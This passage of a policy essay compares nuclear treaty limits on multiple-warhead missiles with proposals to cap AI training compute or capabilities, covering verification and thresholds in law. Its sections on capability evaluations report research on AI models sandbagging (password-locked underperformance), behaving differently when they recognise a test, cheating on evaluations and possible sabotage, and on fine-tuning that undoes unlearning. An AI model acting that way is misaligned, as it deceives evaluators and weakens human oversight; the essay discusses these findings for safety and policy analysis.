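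The Yars is harder to judge. Russia took about 28 years to deploy 285 Topol-Ms and Yars, roughly ten a year. If the ban had held and Russia had built ICBMs at the same rate, its present 324 missiles would carry 324 warheads, 568 fewer than now. Making up the difference would require 568 more single-warhead missiles, which would take some 50 years at the recent rate of about 11 a year and would have broken New START's limit of 700 launchers. Russia's complaint about the cost of single-warhead missiles therefore looks well founded.

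Russia would presumably not have accepted such a gap. It could have put more warheads on submarines, spent more on missiles, asked for a lower common ceiling or withdrawn from the treaty. Nobody can say which it would have chosen. Depending on its choice, the ban would have either produced a safer Russian force or lasted a few years and changed little.

The American case is clearer, because the United States made the required changes without the ban. It retired its Peacekeepers two years after START II's original deadline and finished reducing its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each eleven years after it. The ban would have brought these steps forward and stopped test flights with multiple warheads. It would not have changed the final force, because the United States had good submarines and preferred to keep its warheads on them. The American case is therefore weak evidence for the ban.

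START I offers some evidence that a limit on warheads per missile can affect what a country deploys. The treaty counted the Topol-M as one warhead and barred Russia from deploying it with more. Russia began flight-testing the multiple-warhead Yars in 2007 and put the first ones into service in 2010, soon after START I expired in December 2009. The timing suggests that the rule delayed the Yars, though the missile might not have been ready much sooner anyway.

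### China's silos

No treaty has limited Chinese missiles. In 2015 the Pentagon reported that China had put multiple warheads on some of its DF-5s, large liquid-fuelled missiles based in silos. American analysts think one version carries up to five warheads. The DF-41, which China first showed in a parade in 2019, is a mobile missile that may carry up to three.

In 2021 researchers using satellite images found that China was building about 320 new missile silos in three fields. An American Air Force general told Congress in April that China had probably loaded more than 100 of them and was moving towards a policy of launching on warning (Gebara, 2026). American officials believe the missiles belong to the DF-31 family, which generally carries one warhead. If every silo held a single-warhead missile, the fields would hold about 320 warheads, but with three-warhead DF-41s they would hold about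 960. The silos might look the same from above in either case.

Chinese planners have much the same reasons as Russian planners to want several warheads on a missile. China's arsenal is also far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, so a cap on warheads per missile would restrict a force that is still growing.

The silos have changed the American debate more than anything Russia has built. Aiming two warheads at each of 320 silos would take 640 warheads, about two fifths of what New START allowed. After the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, argued that its limits were no longer relevant while another power was expanding its arsenal. Schneider (2026) quotes this argument with approval in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*.

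### How many warheads each side could add

Both countries store warheads that would fit on missiles already in service. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve and Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in reserve.

About half of the 400 American Minutemen carry the W78, an older warhead small enough for three to fit on one missile. The rest carry the larger W87 and probably have room for only one. Putting three warheads on each missile in the first group would raise the Minuteman total from 400 to 800. The 220 Tridents deployed in 2022 would have carried 1,760 warheads with eight on each, about 780 more than they did. New START led the Navy to close 56 submarine tubes, which could hold another 448 warheads if the Navy reopened them and had enough missiles.

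Together these steps would add about 1,600 warheads and roughly double the deployed American force. Knox (2026) similarly concludes in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, a paper for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that both countries could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and might double their deployed forces within a few years. A report in favour of uploading, summarised by The Washington Times (2025), put the American increase at about 2,200 warheads. That is more than Kristensen and colleagues think the United States has in storage, so it is probably too high.

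Kristensen and colleagues repeat a 2023 estimate that Russia could increase its deployed force by up to 60 percent by uploading warheads. By their own figure, Russia now has enough warheads in storage for an increase of about 45 percent.

How quickly each country could add warheads depends on the weapon. Russia could arm its bombers in hours or days, but filling its submarines could take months and changing the load on every ICBM could take several years. According to the report in The Washington Times, the United States would need months for its Tridents and three to four years for its Minutemen. Crews have to visit each silo separately, and according to TWZ at least some Minutemen would first need a different bus.

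In a sudden race, therefore, the first extra warheads would go onto submarines and bombers, where START II would also have allowed them. At first, the treaty's limits on total warheads would have mattered more than its ban on MIRVed ICBMs. The ban would have mattered later, and would have affected Russia's plans more than American ones, because Russia has half of its deployed strategic warheads on ICBMs.

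### The Sentinel's second warhead

The United States plans to replace the Minuteman III with a new ICBM, the Sentinel. It intends to buy 659 missiles and deploy 400 of them in 450 new silos. The Pentagon's 2024 review put the cost at $141 billion. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) gives the original estimate as about $77.7 billion. The first flight is planned for 2027, according to *Delivering deterrence*, an official DVIDS release, and the Air Force expects the first missiles to enter service in the early 2030s.

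The stated plan is to give each Sentinel one warhead, but in February 2026 a programme official declined to tell reporters how many it could carry, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Visually Comparing Sentinel and Minuteman III ICBM* (2026) examined the first public photograph of the assembled missile and a 2020 Air Force drawing that shows two reentry vehicles. Sentinel's new reentry vehicle is longer and wider than the one a Minuteman can carry three of, so the article puts the likely limit at two.

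A force of 400 Sentinels with two warheads each would carry 800, the same as a fully loaded Minuteman force. At the earlier odds, an attacker aiming two warheads at each silo would still destroy slightly fewer warheads than it used. The size of the reentry vehicle may therefore keep the Sentinel near the break-even point without a treaty. But an attacker aiming only one warhead at each silo would destroy more warheads than it used, and more accurate or powerful warheads would help it further.

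Delays to the Sentinel could also lead the United States to put more warheads on the Minuteman. The Air Force warned in a 2020 briefing that a three-year delay might reduce the number of ICBMs on alert by about 85. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that the Pentagon might respond by loading more warheads on the remaining missiles. Going from one warhead to three on 43 of them would replace the warheads on the 85 lost missiles.

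### Choices after New START expired

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump declined and said American experts should instead work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2026).

Neither government announced an immediate build-up. Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Duma that month that Russia would hold its forces steady for now if the United States did the same, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*. DiNanno said the United States was prepared to expand its forces if the president ordered it. In the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

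The Air Force command that runs the Minuteman missiles told TWZ that it had kept the equipment and training to put more warheads on them. Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said that the "decision space is open" and that he would keep his advice for discussions inside the Pentagon. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*, Congress had already required annual briefings on a 2023 commission's recommendations, which included planning to load more warheads on ICBMs.

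In March the Pentagon announced a review of how many strategic weapons it needs (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*). Officials previewing the results in August talked mostly about limited nuclear options below the strategic level (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). The Arms Control Association (2026) cites an NBC News report that the review will also give less weight to damage limitation, which means destroying enemy missiles before they can be fired. Advocates of putting several warheads back on the Minuteman have relied partly on that mission, so the change would weaken their case, although the need to target Chinese silos strengthens it.

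The argument over adding warheads continued in the autumn. The Federation of American Scientists wrote on 8 October that all Minuteman IIIs normally carry one warhead each. Three weeks later, the American Enterprise Institute published *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, in which Balzer (2026) argued that the administration would be right to add more.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026. Trump said his aim was denuclearisation. Their joint declaration repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the declaration contained no specific reductions and no timetable for negotiations.

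Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the declaration did not mention talks on a three-way treaty either. Trump has wanted one since his first term, and China has always refused because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

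## Whether the missile precedent supports capping AI capabilities instead of scale

The growth in warheads during the 1970s is a good argument against limiting scale alone. SALT I froze the number of launchers, and the United States and the Soviet Union then put more warheads on each one. If a government caps only the computing power used to train AI systems, their capabilities could similarly keep growing, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing power.

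The missile record is less encouraging about capping AI capabilities. Limits on warheads per missile depended on a property that both sides could count and that neither could develop without tests the other could watch. No AI ability that people want to limit has both features, whether it is automating AI research, attacking computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. A cap on such abilities would be harder to check than SALT II's freeze, and governments would probably still need to use developers' computing power to decide which ones to inspect.

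### Thresholds in law and in company policy

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well on vast amounts of text and other data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies from 10²⁶. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, also uses 10²⁶. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, any later substantial modification counts towards the total.

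None of these numbers caps the size of a model, but a developer that trains one above the threshold has to assess risks, report serious incidents or publish its safety plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state bills and international rules are converging on published safety frameworks.

The companies' own frameworks mostly use capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for reaching it. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI. A company that reaches a threshold usually has to add safeguards, but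 it does not have to remove the capability. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help someone make a biological weapon, so it released the model with stricter protections.

Calls for international red lines come closer to a real cap on capabilities. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. They also proposed ruling out systems that could carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. A wider appeal, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, called for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

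The draft SAFE AI Act would let an American regulator cap either AI capabilities or scale. Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft lets the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models even before internal use. Most of these provisions would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law.

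### Published comparisons with nuclear treaties

Mauricio Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asked whether countries could check each other's compliance with rules on AI. He found significant similarities to the nuclear case, in that inspectors would have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, deal with well-resourced cheats and track items with civilian uses across a whole country. The main difference he saw was that governments treated AI security as a fairly low priority and would accept less expense and intrusion for it, though he thought this might change as the risks became more pressing.

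Baker cautiously concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those inspectors had managed in nuclear arms control. But he was writing mainly about AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips, and the preparation he had in mind included secure and affordable ways to check what those chips are doing. A 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, kept to the same scale of development and described six largely independent ways to check compliance, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes.

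*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more pessimistic. It points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. There is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI in advance. Researchers who study the inner workings of models hope to provide one, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

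The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because Baker was mostly considering hardware, while the 2026 paper is about what a model might do. Together, they suggest that a scale cap would be easier to verify than a capability cap. Neither sets out to test AI rules against the limits on warheads per missile, so the closer comparisons here are inferences from the treaty record and have less support than the published findings.

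### Agreement on what is dangerous

The case against MIRVs in silos rested on the exchange ratio. Analysts argued about its inputs, but hardly anyone disputed the formula.

The AI abilities usually listed as dangerous are dangerous for different reasons. Help with biological weapons could give a small group a rare skill, and a single successful attack might be enough to cause serious harm. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws, so the net effect depends partly on who uses it first. Automating AI research could speed up the development of all the other abilities.

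The argument about research comes closest to the theory of silo vulnerability. Suppose a company needs T months to double the ability of its models, and each doubling multiplies the time needed for the next one by r. If better AI saves more research time than harder problems add, r is below 1, and the total time for all later doublings has a limit:

total time = T / (1 − r)

With T at six months and r at 0.5, the limit is 12 months. With r at 0.9 it is five years, and with r at 1 or more there is no limit. No real process doubles forever, because chips, electricity or time for experiments would run out. But the sum shows how strongly the limit depends on r, and that 1 is the break-even point, much as it was for the exchange ratio.

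Cotra writes that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent a further speed-up. This is serious evidence that r could be below 1, but it covers one company and roughly a year, whereas analysts of the 1970s could at least estimate missile accuracy from many test flights.

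AI capabilities also have more peaceful uses than multiple-warhead missiles do. START II's ban needed only one exception, for space launches. Most uses of an AI model that can write software or plan experiments are legitimate, so a ban on either ability would have to block those uses or include many more exceptions.

### Capability evaluations and flight tests

A country could watch its rival's missile flight tests without permission, but outsiders can see an AI evaluation only if the company running it lets them. An evaluation is a set of tasks that measures what a model can do, and it takes place on computers inside the company. The company can also learn a lot about a model by using it, without running an evaluation that anyone could demand to see.

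Verification would therefore have to resemble START I's inspections more than SALT II's satellites and radar. Testing an AI model would be harder than counting RVs, however, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR (2026) raised this concern in its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' work.

A developer could also hide an ability on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects unless the prompt contained a password. An inspector without the password would have recorded the model as harmless. This resembles testing a missile with fewer RVs than it can carry.

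Fine-tuning, which means giving a model a little further training, is a partial remedy for hidden skills. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) found that a few good examples of the hidden skill were often enough to restore it in full. Inspectors would therefore need permission to retrain a copy of the model as well as to question it, and a rival government would be reluctant to grant that because the weights are the product. Inspectors would also need good examples, which are hard to obtain for a skill that exceeds what human experts can do.

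Honest testers face a similar problem, since a model's score depends on the tools, instructions and computing time they give it. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the tester did not try hard enough. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used another AI to read the model's written reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. It also caught the model cheating in many cases. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist of assurances increased METR's confidence in the results. Using such answers is reasonable between a company and a friendly evaluator, but in an arms treaty it would mean relying partly on the word of the country under inspection.

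Under SALT II, a country that encrypted its telemetry kept the data from everyone. METR's work at Anthropic shows a better arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers, but METR had seen that evidence and could publish its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. An independent body that can see secrets without passing them on would be a clear improvement, if rival governments could agree on who runs it.

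Outside reviewers can also catch mistakes in a developer's assessment of its own systems. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked a large speed-up that could come before full automation. A treaty that accepted each developer's own assessment would have no protection against such mistakes, even honest ones.

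### Finding something to count

Warheads come in whole numbers, and everyone agrees what it means for a missile to have ten. The best-known measure of AI ability is METR's time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. METR first estimates how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks. It then has the model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form:

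chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A law could in principle prohibit any model with a horizon above, say, 40 hours.

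Such a cap would be difficult to enforce because measurements of AI capabilities are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's range for one model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and calculated that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. So a model measured at 27 hours could really be at 12 or 62. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

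The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. An error that affects all models equally shifts the whole curve without making it steeper. This favours the SAFE AI Act's approach, since a limit on the rate of growth may be easier to defend in a dispute than a limit on the level. A growth limit would still be slow to apply, because a regulator needs results from several models before it can see a trend. ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR used more skilled people for its harder tasks, which would bias the trend.

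The tests also have to be replaced as models improve, whereas SALT II's negotiators never had to replace the unit they counted in. METR's February progress report (2026) noted that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by then models had nearly exhausted the expanded set too.

Different measures can also give different answers, so a limit on growth could be broken on one test and respected on another. Epoch AI, a research group, found an acceleration on three measures that rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It found none on a fourth, though it had too little data to be sure. The November update from METR included tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations designed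 by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) makes the deeper objection that AI ability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. A five-degree rise in temperature is the same increase in summer and winter, but going from 50 to 60 percent on a benchmark may be a small step or an enormous one. This is a strong objection to capping general ability or its growth. It is weaker against a ban on a specific act, such as taking over a defined computer network without human help, because a tester only has to record whether the model did it.

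Anthropic's threshold has already led to differing judgments in the absence of an agreed unit. The threshold is a doubled pace, which matched METR's estimate, but the estimate had a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. In the same week, Anthropic said in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra read METR's report as showing that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The three statements differed because the evidence was close to the line and the rule allowed a company to use forecasts, not because anyone was hiding anything about the definition.

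Some proposals base the threshold on harm instead. A draft bill from Anthropic would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Such harm can be counted only after a disaster, so blocking a model beforehand would require somebody to predict it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a similar complaint about a proposed federal framework. It found that there were no agreed methods for evaluating self-improvement, loss of control or even cyber and weapons abilities, and that the plan left CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would be measuring.

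Arms negotiators dealt with part of this problem by agreeing to count every missile of a type alike. A regulator could similarly give every copy and modified version of a model the best score that any qualified tester has obtained from that model. The score would still be uncertain, but a developer could no longer escape a limit by pointing to a version that performs worse.

### Getting a removed ability back

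Restoring an ability to an AI model can be much quicker than putting warheads back on a missile, depending on how the developer removed that ability.

Most developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, so the model resembles a missile with empty places on its bus and the spare warheads stored nearby. A more ambitious approach, called unlearning, tries to erase the knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested it in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024). In models treated with one leading unlearning method, fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the hazardous abilities.

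Leaving the material out of the training data from the start works better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats before training. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) of that material. They could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might. So filtering doesn't protect against better tools, and the experiment used fairly small models. Filtering also suits narrow knowledge much better than research skill, which a model may acquire from nearly all of its training text.

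Arms negotiators could assume that a destroyed missile was gone, but a developer can delete a model and keep a copy on a few disks. If the developer has published the weights, as several companies have, thousands of other people have copies that no agreement can recover. Any useful limit on a model with public weights therefore has to apply before release.

### A freeze compared with a ban

A freeze modelled on SALT II would list existing AI models, record what each has done in tests, and prohibit anything better. It would be relatively easy to accept because nobody would have to give anything up. But it would share the flaw that the Minuteman III exposed in SALT II, because companies that expected a freeze would hurry to demonstrate more capabilities before the cut-off.

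The speed of AI progress makes this worse. At a doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. In the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect, they would double five times, so a 27-hour horizon would grow to 864 hours, or more than 20 working weeks. SALT II took over four and a half years to get from the Vladivostok outline to the signing. The present trend may not last, but a freeze that takes even two years to negotiate would protect against very little of what worries people today.

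A ban like START II's would take away something companies already use. The direct cost would be small next to that of the 600 new missiles Russia thought it needed, since a company can stop using a model in an afternoon. But once AI had doubled the pace of research at a leading company, giving up that AI would hand a large advantage to any rival that cheated or stayed outside the agreement.

The better model may be the ban on MIRV tests that the United States and the Soviet Union could have agreed to in 1969, before either had finished testing. Fully automated AI research, in which no person chooses the experiments or reviews the results, may still be at that early stage, although partly automated research is past it. A rule against removing people from the process would therefore require companies to give up something most of them don't yet rely on, while letting them keep their present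 tools. Checking compliance would require inspectors who know how the company works, which is roughly the role the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would have.

The choice of limit also affects who is constrained most. A common ceiling on compute would most constrain the countries and companies with the most chips, while a common ceiling on capabilities would affect everyone near the frontier, including those who got there through clever methods on modest hardware. A country with many chips would therefore probably prefer to limit capabilities, and one with few would prefer to limit compute. Russians complained that START II favoured American forces, and countries negotiating an AI treaty might make similar complaints.

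### The case for limiting compute

The great advantage of compute is that a developer knows the number before training starts. For most large language models, a common approximation is:

training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters, or weights, on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the Californian threshold.

An outsider can roughly estimate compute from the hardware. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and is busy 40 percent of the time completes about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. Reaching 10²⁶ in that time takes about 32,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they draw 45 megawatts, as much as a small town. A company could spread the work over several sites or more months, but it can't easily hide that many chips from a government that tracks their sale, so in this respect compute is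 about as easy to see as a missile silo.

Its weakness is also like the silo's. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If a model needs C operations today, then after t months an equally good one needs:

C × 0.5^(t/8)

Language models became four times as efficient to train in about 16 months. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would fit under a cap of 10²⁶ in about 27 months, or in 13 or 14 if AI doubled the pace of efficiency research. Warheads per American launcher took ten years to grow by a similar factor, so a fixed compute cap would probably become outdated sooner than SALT I's launcher ceiling did.

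A regulator could lower the cap as methods improve. But every reduction would cover more developers, including many with no interest in dangerous work, and smaller data centres, whose chips are harder to find. Training compute is also a poor guide to any specific danger. ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, far below any of the legal thresholds. Developers can also add to a model's abilities after training by giving it better tools or more time on each problem.

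### Using both limits together

SALT II limited both the number of MIRVed ICBMs and the number of warheads on each, and dropping either limit would have allowed thousands more Soviet warheads.

A similar product matters for AI, because a developer can run many copies of a model at once:

total work = number of copies × work done by each copy

A cap on ability limits what each copy of a model can do, but not how many copies a company runs. A company could still run a million copies of a model just below the cap. Even if each were only moderately good at research, a million of them working nonstop might speed up AI research a great deal. The number of copies depends on chips, so a compute limit meant to restrain automated research has to cover the chips that run models as well as those that train them. None of the training thresholds does this.

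Proposed and enacted laws have combined measures of scale and capability in several ways. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, drafted a model bill that put systems in tiers. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB*, a system became "medium-concern" at 10²⁴ operations, while the next tier depended on whether it had a capability that could pose major security risks. The EU's law starts from compute but lets a developer argue that its model is harmless, and lets the European Commission add a smaller model that is not harmless. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI choose between limits on inputs and limits on growth in capabilities.

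The most workable version uses both compute and evaluations. Inspectors would use compute to identify which developers they must visit, even before a model exists. Evaluation results would then determine what a developer may do with the model, with the limit set well below the level that causes alarm. If a measurement could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, a rule meant to stop models at 100 hours would have to stop them at about 43. Developers would correctly object that this forbids many safe models. START I's type rules also made countries count warheads they did not have, and both governments accepted this because they could not check anything more precise.
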